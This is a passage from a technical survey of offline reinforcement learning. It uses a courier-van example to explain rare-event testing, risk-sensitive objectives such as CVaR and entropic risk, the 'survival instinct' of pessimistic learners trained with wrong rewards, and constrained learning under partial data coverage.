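The tester can draw dangerous conditions more often than they occur under P₀ and then reduce the weight of each result in proportion. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one delivery round in 10,000, the van hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases, and no other event causes injuries. The overall rate is again 1 in 100,000. If a pedestrian steps out in each of 1,000 simulated rounds, about 100 end in injury. Dividing the simulated injury rate by 10,000 estimates the real rate with a standard error of about 10%, a precision that would take 10 million ordinary rounds.

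Importance weighting works well here because the tester chooses which events to sample, but it works badly in the school example because the couriers had already chosen their speeds. It also becomes difficult when danger depends on many variables. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with their number, which is why most tests of this kind cover only short scenes with a few other road users.

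Newer simulators model longer stretches of traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes with Autoware Universe, an open driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times its figure for an average human driver. The test gave the system perfect information about its surroundings, so it measured planning and not perception. Crashes were also frequent enough, at about one every 240 miles, to make the rate easy to measure. The result doesn't show that the same number of episodes would be enough for a car as safe as a human driver, which by the same figures would crash about once in 540,000 miles.

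Waymo instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software on them in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These tests concentrate on rare and severe crashes, but they include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

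All these methods depend on how well the simulator matches real traffic. Liu and Feng point out that when dangerous behaviour has a probability of around one in a million, even a tiny absolute error in modelling other road users can be serious. In the pedestrian example, the firm must take the figure of one round in 10,000 from real records. If pedestrians actually step out three times as often, the true injury rate is three times the estimate, however many rounds the firm simulates.

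## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

So far, the injury estimates have been used to compute an average cost, which weights each outcome by its frequency. A designer can instead give bad outcomes extra weight. This doesn't change the records or their coverage, but it can greatly change how many records are enough.

Suppose the courier firm has logged 5,000 rounds on each of two routes. Each route makes up half of the log, so the concentrability coefficient is 2 under every objective, whichever route is better. On the fast route, the van scored 10 points in 96% of rounds, and in the other 4% it got stuck and scored 0. On the steady route, it scored 8 every time.

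Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average score over the worst fraction α of rounds. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible score. For the fast route at α = 5%, the worst rounds are the 4% that scored 0 and another 1% that scored 10, so the CVaR is 2.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but gives low scores exponentially more weight:

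$$\rho_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

Here X is the score and β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. When β is close to 0, the formula gives the average.

The last column of the table assumes that the steady route scores 0 in 0.06% of rounds, the highest rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with 5,000 records without a score of 0.

| Criterion | Fast route | Steady route, as recorded | Steady route, with unseen failures |
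|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.60 | 8 | 7.995 |
| CVaR, worst half | 9.20 | 8 | 7.99 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.00 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 9.34 | 8 | 7.99 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 3.22 | 8 | 6.97 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The stricter criteria favour the steady route, but they also depend more on failures the log may have missed. Such failures could lower the steady route's average by 0.005 points, its entropic score at β = 1 by about one point, and its worst outcome by all eight points.

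### A common form for attitudes to risk

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat all these criteria together. An optimised certainty equivalent has the form

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(X) = \sup_b\big\{\,b + \mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]\,\big\}.$$

One can read b as a score the firm counts on, and the utility function u as its valuation of any surplus or shortfall. The function u never decreases, bends downwards, and passes through zero with a slope of 1. (Where it has a corner at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side.)

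| Objective | Utility u(t) | Steepest slope L |
|---|---|---|
| Average | t | 1 |
| CVaR | t/α for shortfalls, 0 for surpluses | 1/α |
| Entropic risk | (1 − e^(−βt))/β | e^(βH) |
| Worst outcome | −∞ for shortfalls, 0 for surpluses | infinite |

The slopes apply to a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no shortfall exceeds H. For the fast route at α = 5%, the best b is 10. The van falls 10 points short in 4% of rounds, and each missing point counts 20 times, which gives 10 − 0.04 × 10 × 20 = 2, as before. A steep utility magnifies errors in the estimated frequency of bad rounds, just as it magnifies the bad rounds themselves.

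### Risk over the whole task or at each step

When there is more than one decision, the designer must also choose whether to apply the criterion once, to the total score, or at every step, to the score still to come.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. It then chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The designer wants a high CVaR at α = 25%.

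If the learner ignores the first payment, the total has a CVaR of 0.5 whichever option it takes. Gambling only when the first payment was 0 raises the CVaR to 0.75, because the total is then 1.5 with probability 7/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. When CVaR applies at each step instead, the gamble is worth 0, which is what it pays in its worst quarter of cases, so the learner always takes the certain 0.5.

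An objective based on the total can thus reward risk-taking after a bad start, as when the driver of a late van speeds up. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the step-by-step form for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter, where a control failure at any moment could be fatal. They consider the total more suitable for finance, where a bad outcome costs money but is not fatal. However, in the example, the policy chosen by the step-by-step form gives a CVaR of the total that is a third lower than the best achievable.

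### What a steep utility costs

For risk over the total, Wang and colleagues adapt pessimistic value iteration:

1. Add to each state a number b, the score still needed to reach a chosen target. Every reward reduces it.
2. Work backwards from the last step, using u to value the final surplus or shortfall. At each state and action, subtract a penalty of order HL/√n(s,a), where n(s,a) is the number of records.
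3. Compare the possible starting targets and keep the best.

Because the policy takes b as an input, it can act differently after a bad start. Each state and action has a fixed reward, so the learner can calculate how b changes, and the dataset doesn't need records of every combination of state and running total.

With K recorded trajectories, S states and a concentrability coefficient of C for the best policy, the loss is at most of order

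$$H^2 L\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,S}{K}},$$

ignoring logarithms and a small error from rounding b. The number of trajectories that guarantees a given tolerance therefore grows with L². For CVaR at 5%, L is 20, so the guarantee takes 400 times as many trajectories as it does for the average. For entropic risk with βH = 10, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, though this comes from a uniform bound on the slope and is probably much too high.

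Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which contains the same √(CS/K) multiplied by √H and by a factor that depends on the utility. In the problems they construct, good outcomes have a probability of only about 1/(2H), so the worst outcomes make up almost the whole distribution and the CVaR is zero for nearly any α. With ten steps, the factor is zero for every α below 95%. For risk-averse entropic risk, the factor stays bounded as the horizon grows. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the extra error allowed by the upper bound is unavoidable for either criterion.

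An earlier result by a different group fills part of the gap for CVaR. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) compare two actions that score 1 or 0 and have nearly equal failure rates. If one fails 5% of the time and the other 4%, their average scores differ by only 0.01, but at α = 5% their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. Just reducing the standard error of an action's estimated failure rate to one percentage point takes about 500 records of that action. In general, detecting a CVaR difference of Δ in such a case takes on the order of 1/(αΔ²) records.

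Their theorem is about a learner that gathers its own data, but the problem is hard because the two actions produce similar outcomes, and recorded outcomes are just as similar. CVaR at 5% therefore multiplies the data requirement by at least about 20 in the worst case, and the general guarantees allow for 400. Wang, Kallus and Sun close this gap by assuming that every policy's total score varies continuously, with a probability density that stays above some minimum. The fast route violates this assumption because it scores either 10 or 0. An injury with a large fixed penalty would violate it too.

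CVaR needs only moderately more data because it never counts an outcome at more than 1/α times its frequency. At α = 5%, an injury that happens once in 100,000 rounds counts as if it happened at most once in 5,000. CVaR therefore protects only weakly against very rare harms, unless they also carry a very large loss.

### Entropic risk over long horizons

Entropic risk has no such limit on the extra weight. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, apply it at each step of a discounted process with rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that in the worst case the number of records must be at least of order

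$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)\,\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\,\big(e^{x}+e^{-x}-2\big),\qquad x=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here C is a slightly weaker coefficient that caps occupancy at 1/S, and x is β times the largest possible return. When x is small, the bracket is close to x², so β cancels and the expression becomes SC/((1−γ)³ε²), the rate for the ordinary average.

For larger x, the ratio to that rate is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)/x², which is 1.09 at x = 1 and about 6 at x = 5. With β = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 gives x = 10 and a ratio of about 220, and one of 0.95 gives x = 20 and a ratio of about 1.2 million.

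The hard problems in the proof have decision states that lead either to the largest possible return or to zero. A single decision that scores 10 or 0 shows where the exponential comes from. With β = 1, the entropic score is 9.37 if the van fails in 4 rounds out of 100,000 and 9.26 if it fails in 5, a difference of 0.11, which is about 1,100 times the difference in average score. Telling the two failure rates apart takes about 450,000 records, the number at which the standard error of the estimated rate equals the difference between the rates. Under the average objective, a difference of 0.11 in score is hardest to detect when the van fails about half the time, and even then the same calculation gives about 2,000 records. The ratio of the two record counts is again about 220.

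The theorem applies to discount factors of at least 3/4 and to small tolerances. Its constant is deliberately conservative, but the number of records required can still be large. With eight states, C = 1, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the loosest tolerance the theorem allows (about 0.0035), every learner given 110,000 records or fewer misses the tolerance at least one time in eight on some problem. At γ = 0.95, again with the loosest tolerance allowed, the same is true for up to about 4.9 billion records.

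How worrying this is depends on whether anyone would choose such an objective. With β = 1 and scores up to 10, the firm would give up 0.69 points per round to remove a 1-in-22,000 chance of scoring 0, which is about 1,500 times the expected loss from such failures. With β = 0.1, x is 1 and the bound is only 9% higher than the bound for the average. Extending the horizon at a fixed β makes the objective more extreme, because x grows with the horizon.

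### States that count for more than their frequency

Bahrami and colleagues also give a pessimistic algorithm whose data requirement has the same exponential form, but with an extra factor of 1/((1−γ)d), where d is the smallest occupancy that the best policy gives to any state. If the best policy spends one step in 10,000 in some state, the guarantee requires at least 10,000 times as many records as it would without the factor. If the best policy never reaches some state, there is no guarantee. It is not yet known whether the factor is necessary.

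Something like it seems unavoidable when risk applies at each step. An error in a rarely visited state has little effect on the average, because each state contributes in proportion to how often it is visited. CVaR at each step instead values a policy as if the process kept moving to the worst share α of next states. Du and colleagues show that over H steps this can raise a state's weight to as much as 1/α^(H−1) times its visit frequency. With four steps and α = 5%, a state that the van reaches once in 8,000 rounds could count as if the van reached it in every round.

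Du and colleagues study learners that collect their own data. The smallest probability of visiting a reachable state appears in both their upper and lower bounds on the learner's total shortfall, so at small α, having to learn about rare states does add to the shortfall.

For a fixed log, the concentrability coefficient can therefore be falsely reassuring, because it is based on ordinary occupancy, whereas an objective of this kind depends on a distribution that gives more weight to bad luck. Wang and colleagues state a bound for step-by-step risk that uses only ordinary coverage, but its proof assumes that underestimating the values of next states lowers the risk measure by no more than it lowers their average. CVaR doesn't have this property. If the estimated value is 0 instead of 1 in one case out of ten, the average falls by 0.1 and the CVaR at 10% falls by 1.

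### When no number of samples is enough

As α approaches 0, the bounds for CVaR grow without limit. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that this is more than a weakness of the bounds. If the utility reaches minus infinity at some finite shortfall, no finite number of samples guarantees a near-optimal policy on every problem, except for a group of utilities that all reduce to the ordinary average. This holds even when the learner can use a simulator to sample any action in any state any number of times, so no coverage condition can remove this limitation.

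The worst-outcome objective is the simplest case. Suppose the firm can take the steady route or leave its parcels at a depot, and it knows that using the depot always earns 5 points. The learner has n samples of the steady route. In world A, the route always scores 8. In world B, it scores 0 with probability 0.01/n and 8 otherwise.

- In world A, the steady route's worst outcome is 8, so it is the better choice by 3 points.
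- In world B, its worst outcome is 0, so the depot is better by 5 points.
- In world B, the chance of seeing no failure in n samples is (1 − 0.01/n)ⁿ, which is about 99%.

As with the two worlds in the harm log, a learner that sees only clean samples can't tell which world it is in, so in at least one of them it makes the wrong choice almost half the time. Collecting a hundred times as many samples doesn't help, because failures in world B could also be a hundred times rarer.

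Under the average objective, the two worlds are just as hard to tell apart, but the learner doesn't need to. The steady route's average in world B is 8 − 0.08/n, so it is the better choice in both worlds. Its CVaR at 5% is at least 8 − 1.6/n, which leads to the same choice. The average and the CVaR change gradually as a failure becomes more likely, but the worst outcome drops from 8 to 0 as soon as a failure becomes possible.

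Mortensen and Talebi also prove the converse for risk applied at each step. If the utility is finite for every shortfall, a learner with a simulator can reach any tolerance with a finite number of samples. The impossibility also holds for risk applied to the total.

Du and colleagues have a result that seems to conflict with this. For the worst-outcome objective, their learner's total shortfall stays below a constant no matter how many episodes it runs, but the constant is specific to the environment. Once every possible next state has appeared, the learner can compute the minimum exactly and stops making mistakes. But it has no way to detect when this has happened, because a next state that hasn't appeared may be impossible or just rare. So Du and colleagues found no way to build confidence intervals for this objective or to decide when the learner should stop.

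### How prior knowledge changes the answer

These lower bounds all describe the hardest problem the assumptions allow, and many logs are easier. The fast route has a 4% failure rate, far above the rates near 1 in 22,000 that make entropic risk hard to estimate at β = 1. Its 5,000 records give the entropic score a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the average. Estimating the entropic score as precisely as the average would take about six times as many records, instead of 220 times.

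The steady route is the harder one to assess under the stricter objectives, even though it has no recorded failures. Its true failure rate could still be in a range where small differences change entropic risk a lot, so its score at β = 1 could be anywhere from about 7 to 8.

Unseen failures matter much less when the firm knows how bad a round can be. If it knows that the steady route can never score below 6, perhaps because the van can always turn back, an unseen failure rate of 0.06% would lower the entropic score at β = 1 by at most 0.004 points instead of one point. The route's worst outcome would beat the depot's 5, so the firm could choose the route without any records. The impossibility theorem also depends on how widely returns can vary. If they can never vary by as much as the shortfall at which the utility becomes minus infinity, the infinite penalty never applies.

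A limit on how rare a failure can be also makes the worst-outcome problem finite. If a failure that can happen at all has a probability of at least q, about 3/q clean rounds are enough to rule it out at 95% confidence. The argument of Mortensen and Talebi shows that about 2.3/q are necessary at the same confidence. For the choice between the steady route and the depot, this gives:

| What the firm knows about the steady route | Clean records needed |
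|---|---|
| Whether it can fail | 0 |
| A possible failure happens at least once in 1,000 rounds | about 3,000 |
| A possible failure happens at least once in 100,000 rounds | about 300,000 |
| Neither | no number is enough |

The worst-outcome objective depends only on which outcomes are possible, so an engineer who can list them all needs no frequencies. But a log mainly records frequencies, and 5,000 clean rounds can't show whether failure is impossible or happens once in half a million rounds. The engineer therefore has to get the list, or the limit q, from knowledge of the van and the road.

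## When the data shape behaviour more than the reward

In some experiments the reward hardly matters, contrary to the assumption in the calculations so far that a learner's policy depends on it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used data from a partly trained policy to train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to move forward quickly without falling. They then repeated the training with every reward set to zero, with random rewards, and with the true rewards negated. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100, training with the true reward led to a score of 85, and training with the three wrong rewards led to scores between 91 and 94. Copying the recorded actions scored only 53.

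The data can shape behaviour more than the reward does even if a dataset's adequacy depends on the objective. Information about an objective can enter a dataset without any reward, through decisions about whom to record and when to stop recording.

### How pessimism keeps a policy inside the data

Backups pass penalties on to earlier decisions, so a pessimistic learner avoids even well-recorded actions if they later lead to unrecorded situations. Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for the trained policy's resulting tendency to stay within the data's support over the long run.

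They describe it as a constrained decision process. Let r̃ be the reward attached to the records, right or wrong, and let c(s,a) be 1 for state-action pairs outside the support and 0 for pairs inside it. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0,$$

where V is the expected discounted sum of r̃ or c. Nobody programs this constraint into the learner. It follows from pessimism, and changing the reward doesn't change it.

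The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic learner performs well under many rewards at once, including any that match r̃ on the support and are very low elsewhere. One such reward subtracts 1,000 points from r̃ for each step outside the support. If r̃ lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns of any two policies under r̃ differ by at most 20. A policy that stays inside the support incurs no penalty, and with enough data the learned policy must do nearly as well under this reward. It can therefore take at most about 20/1,000 = 0.02 discounted steps outside the support on average.

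Imitation has no such long-run effect. It chooses an action that people often took in the current state, even if the records of that action end in a crash a few steps later.

### The lava and the key

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid that contains lava and a key. An agent has 20 steps and can move forward or turn at each one. It earns 1 point for reaching the key, where it can then stay without losing points. It loses 1 point for touching lava and 0.01 for any other step. The dataset's 500 episodes are 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava.

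Imitation follows the more common route and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible result, whether it is given the true rewards or zero, random or negated ones.

Suppose all rewards are zero, the penalty for an action with n records is 1/√n, and the agent reaches the lava at the fifth step. Each of the 20 steps on the key route has at least 100 records, so the penalties add up to at most 2. The lava route has more records per step, but they stop after five steps. In place of the missing 15 steps, the learner uses the lowest value the method allows, which is −16 here. This makes the key route worth about −2 and the lava route about −16. With negated rewards, the totals are about −2.9 and −16.2, so even a reward for touching the lava does not make up for the missing steps.

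If recording had continued for all 20 steps after the agent touched the lava, each step on the lava route would have had at least 400 records, and the penalties would have added up to at most 1. With zero rewards, the learner would have chosen the lava route because it had more records. With true rewards, it would still have chosen the key, by about −1.1 to −2.2. In the original dataset, the learner avoided the lava even with zero rewards because recording stopped when the agent touched it.

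### Positive data bias

Whether staying within the data leads to good behaviour depends on which policies can do so. Li and colleagues define a data distribution as 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards R̃ if

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde R}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon+O(\delta)\quad\text{for all }\delta\ge 0.$$

Here r is the true reward, π* is the best policy under it, and Π_r̃(δ) contains the policies that solve the constrained problem for r̃ to within δ. A learner that optimises any reward in the set while staying within the support loses little more than ε under r, so a small ε means a strong bias.

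Data collected only from the best policy have an infinitely strong positive bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data's support. Data from poor policies can also have a positive bias if longer episodes come closer to the best result. This often happens when a supervisor stops a robot or a treatment before it does serious damage.

The definition of positive bias includes the true reward, so a dataset can be positively biased for one objective and not for another. For example, records that favour fast delivery may work against careful driving. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the best policy under the true reward. So although the experiments show that a learner may not need correct reward labels, the designer's objective still determines whether the data are adequate.

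### Where wrong rewards worked and where they failed

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, including those they used to choose settings. Of their five learners, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and the decision transformer predicts which actions would lead to a requested score. They used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World simulator. The D4RL datasets cover Hopper, the two-legged robot Walker2d and the running robot HalfCheetah.

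The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten runs. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from the many policies a learner tried during training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of two skill levels.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
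| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

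Wrong rewards worked well on Hopper's medium data. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, and scores are almost proportional to episode length. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000, while ATAC's policies lasted at least 997 steps under every wrong reward. Wrong rewards also worked with ATAC on all three expert datasets.

A Hopper robot can stay upright without moving forward. The true reward includes a point for each step upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 on this scale. With negated rewards and random data, ATAC's policy stayed up for 959 steps on average and scored 30.5, so the robot probably stood almost still. PSPI's policy did the same on the replay data, staying up for 1,000 steps and scoring 31.0. Pessimism kept the robot from falling, and the negated reward then favoured the slowest way of staying up.

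The replay data contain many ways to stay upright, so the learner needs a reward to choose a good one. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length gives no information about quality. With every wrong reward, ATAC performed much worse than imitation on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data.

Some low scores that seem to come from wrong rewards are instead caused by missing data. On Hopper's expert data, CQL scored 0.7 with zero rewards, compared with 101.2 with the true reward. But all wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d also left out the transitions in which the robot fell. With the true reward and those transitions left out, CQL still scored only 0.6, so the zero rewards did not cause the low score. On the replay data, ATAC and PSPI still scored 99 under these conditions, so their losses there do come from the wrong rewards.

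The team removed these transitions because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling. Removing them supplied some information about safety even when the team set every reward to zero. The team also used true scores to choose settings for each dataset and type of reward, which a designer with only the wrong reward could not do. A typical user might therefore get worse results.

In the Meta-World tests, the true reward was never positive, so its negation rewarded the robot for every step it spent failing. ATAC still inserted a peg in 92% of trials with negated rewards, compared with 82% with true rewards and 58% for imitation. But when the task was opening a drawer, training with zero rewards succeeded in only 35% of trials, compared with 72% for true rewards and 88% for imitation. The successes again depended on how the recordings ended. Li and colleagues marked the goal as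 a final state, which the learner treats as lasting forever, and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. They note that the original simulator makes every episode equally long, which generally removes the positive bias.

### Earlier tests with zero and constant rewards

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already found that many D4RL datasets don't need an informative reward to produce a good policy. They wanted to compare methods for learning rewards from human judgements. That comparison makes sense only on datasets where a better reward leads to a better policy, so they tested each dataset by replacing all its rewards with zero or with their average.

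The published scores are for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that did better than expected. On HalfCheetah's medium data, AWR scored 4,096 with true rewards, 3,984 with the average reward and 3,898 with zeros. In a maze where the recorded robot had travelled to random destinations, the corresponding scores were 135, 31 and 35. The reward mattered in the maze because the recorded trips did not favour the destination the designer wanted.

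With zero rewards, no action does better than expected, so AWR reduces to imitation. The tests therefore measure how much the true reward adds to imitation, but they do not explain why ATAC, trained with wrong rewards, did far better than imitation on Hopper's medium data.

Shin and colleagues concluded that learners don't need a reward when all the data come from experts. Their HalfCheetah results are weak evidence for this because AWR failed to learn expert behaviour under any reward. Even with the true reward, it scored only 468 on the expert data, about a ninth of its score on the medium data. The later ATAC scores of 92 to 94 are much better evidence.

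### When a new safety objective has no effect

Narrow, well-chosen data can protect against a bad reward, but they can also stop a correct new reward from changing behaviour. HalfCheetah's true reward is mostly forward speed, so the negated reward favours running backwards. ATAC, trained on expert data with the negated reward, still produced a policy that ran forwards and scored 93.1. The data protected the designer if the negation was a mistake, but the result is a failure if the designer wanted the robot to run backwards.

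Li and colleagues chose their pessimism settings to get good forward running, so the designer could choose less pessimistic ones. But the learner would then have to rely on value estimates for unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, relabelling cannot easily correct social biases in a dataset.

The two-state van log shows how this resistance depends on the number of records. A fast step earns 1 point, and the designer adds a fine for each fast step on the school street. With perfect knowledge of the transitions, the careful policy becomes best when the fine exceeds 1.2 points. A pessimistic learner with a penalty of 2/√n needs a larger fine:

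| Records of slow driving on the school street | Fine needed to change the policy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.33 points |
| 2 | 2.86 points |
| 0 | No fine is enough |

The first two rows assume the estimated transitions happen to be exact. In the last row, as in the harm log, raising the fine also lowers the value the learner gives to slow driving, so fast driving always scores higher.

The protective side of the same effect is the reason why some safety methods remove unsafe transitions before training.

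### What wider data change

More varied data can raise the best achievable result while making a wrong reward more harmful. On Hopper, ATAC's score with the true reward rose from 84.8 on the medium data to 101.5 on the more varied replay data, but its lowest score with a wrong reward fell from 91.5 to 48.1. On HalfCheetah, the expert and medium-expert data gave similar scores with the true reward, but with zero rewards the expert data gave a score twice as high.

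Li and colleagues conclude that collecting a large and varied dataset may be unnecessary or even harmful. That advice suits a designer who has one objective, doubts the reward, and has records of people who already behaved well by that objective. The courier firm's objective has changed, so the advice does not suit it. In the ExORL experiments, which favoured exploratory data, Yarats and colleagues relabelled the records with correct rewards for each new task.

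Varied data can even serve opposite objectives. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached, each lasting 200 steps whatever the pole did. They learned rewards from comparisons between short recorded clips, then used those rewards to train policies offline. In the data, the pole swung clockwise in view for 71 steps per episode, compared with 128 under a policy trained to swing it clockwise. For anticlockwise swinging, the figure rose from 72 to 190. In a maze, 25 further comparisons were enough to teach a robot to take a longer route to its goal that avoided a forbidden area.

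Training can make use of this variety only if the reward is good enough. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used Meta-World replay data that its team had collected for tests of this kind. On a box-closing task, the true reward led to 93% success, compared with 10% for a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons and 52% for the team's improved model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewards learned in the standard way bunched in the middle of the range and led to substantially lower scores than true rewards.

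*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a similar dependence in scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. Random schedules can be useful training data because they include alternatives to which a pessimistic learner assigns low values when trained on a narrow dataset. This advantage shrank or reversed when the learner lacked complete schedules or a reward that matched the objective.

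### Using wrong rewards as a test

A designer can use the same experiment to check whether an old dataset responds to a new objective:

1. Relabel the data with the new reward and train a policy.
2. Train again with zero, random and negated rewards, using the same learner and the same procedure for choosing settings.
3. Score every policy by the new objective and compare the results.

If only the new reward leads to a good score, the learner is using that reward. If every reward leads to a good score, the data or the learner's pessimism may be enough to produce the behaviour, and the score is no evidence that the new reward is correct. If every score is poor, the data may lack the desired behaviour, or the learner may be failing.

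Li and colleagues estimate positive bias from the wrong-reward scores by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three scores. With the best achievable return set at 100, ATAC's results give estimates of about 12 for Hopper's medium data, 1.9 for its replay data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate is infinite when the worst score equals or exceeds the best achievable return, as it does for Hopper's expert data.

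A low estimate alone doesn't show that the learner responds to the right reward. Hopper's random data have an estimate of 1.2, but the true reward led to a score of only 5.6. Shin and colleagues therefore measure how far the true-reward score exceeds the best uninformative baseline, as a percentage of its lead over the worst one. They kept D4RL datasets where this figure reached about 20%. HalfCheetah's random data get 20% on this measure but got 539% in their 2021 version, which divided by the true-reward score itself, because that score was close to zero.

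Changing the reward changes the learned behaviour in only one of the courier firm's two logs. In the harm log, a pessimistic learner chooses the fast action whether the designer penalises harm, ignores it or rewards it, so the safety label does not affect the choice. In the two-state van log, zero rewards produce the hurried policy, while a three-point fine produces the careful one.

Researchers now use such checks when choosing benchmarks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects Meta-World data on which random or constant rewards fail. Because of the survival instinct, Yang and colleagues use ExORL's exploratory data instead of D4RL. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports a true-reward score and a zero-reward score for every task.

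Whether the data shape behaviour more than the reward depends on the learner as well as the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained three learners to brake for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle. Setting the reward labels to zero had little effect on BPPO but a much larger effect on IQL and CQL. A firm that changes its learner should therefore repeat the test.

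Scoring the policies usually requires a simulator or a trial on the road. Without either, the firm can compare the actions the policies choose in recorded states. This shows whether the new reward changed the van's behaviour, but not whether the change made anyone safer.

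## Safety constraints learned from data without violations

A fine for dangerous driving lets enough speed pay for any amount of danger. A constrained decision process caps the danger instead:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le \ell.$$

Here J_r and J_c are the policy's average reward and average cost under its occupancy, and ℓ is the cost limit. A hard constraint is stricter and allows no violation at any step.

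### How the cost limit changes the coverage required

In the two-state van log, suppose each fast step earns 1 point and each fast step on the school street also incurs one unit of cost. The hurried policy spends a third of its discounted time on fast school-street steps, and the careful policy spends none. If a constraint limits this share to ℓ, with ℓ between 0 and 1/3, the best policy spends 0.4 − 1.2ℓ of its discounted time driving slowly past the school, which is just enough to meet the limit.

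| Cost limit ℓ | Chance of driving slowly past the school | Points per step | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 12% | 0.96 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 44% | 0.84 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 74% | 0.72 | 14 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 20 |

Every row uses the same records. With a fine, the coefficient jumps from 1.11 to 20 when the fine passes 1.2 points, but with a cap it rises steadily as the limit tightens. If the log had no slow driving past the school, the coefficient would be infinite for every limit below a third, because no policy within the log's support could meet such a limit.

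### Guarantees under partial coverage

Many constrained learners enforce the cost limit with an adjustable penalty. They train a policy, estimate its cost, then raise the penalty if the cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise. This requires a good cost estimate for every policy tried, including those the data cover badly. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains that the method therefore needs strong coverage again, even if the data cover the final policy well.

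Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, avoided this for linear decision processes. Their method needs records in proportion to 1/ε², where an earlier efficient method with similar coverage needed 1/ε⁴ and could not handle constraints. Ko and colleagues extended the result to general function classes. Their learner looks for weights that make the records resemble the target policy's occupancy, and no weight may exceed a known bound C on the coefficient. With n records, the policy it returns very probably falls short of the best permitted reward, and misses each constraint, by at most about

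$$\varepsilon_n \approx C\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

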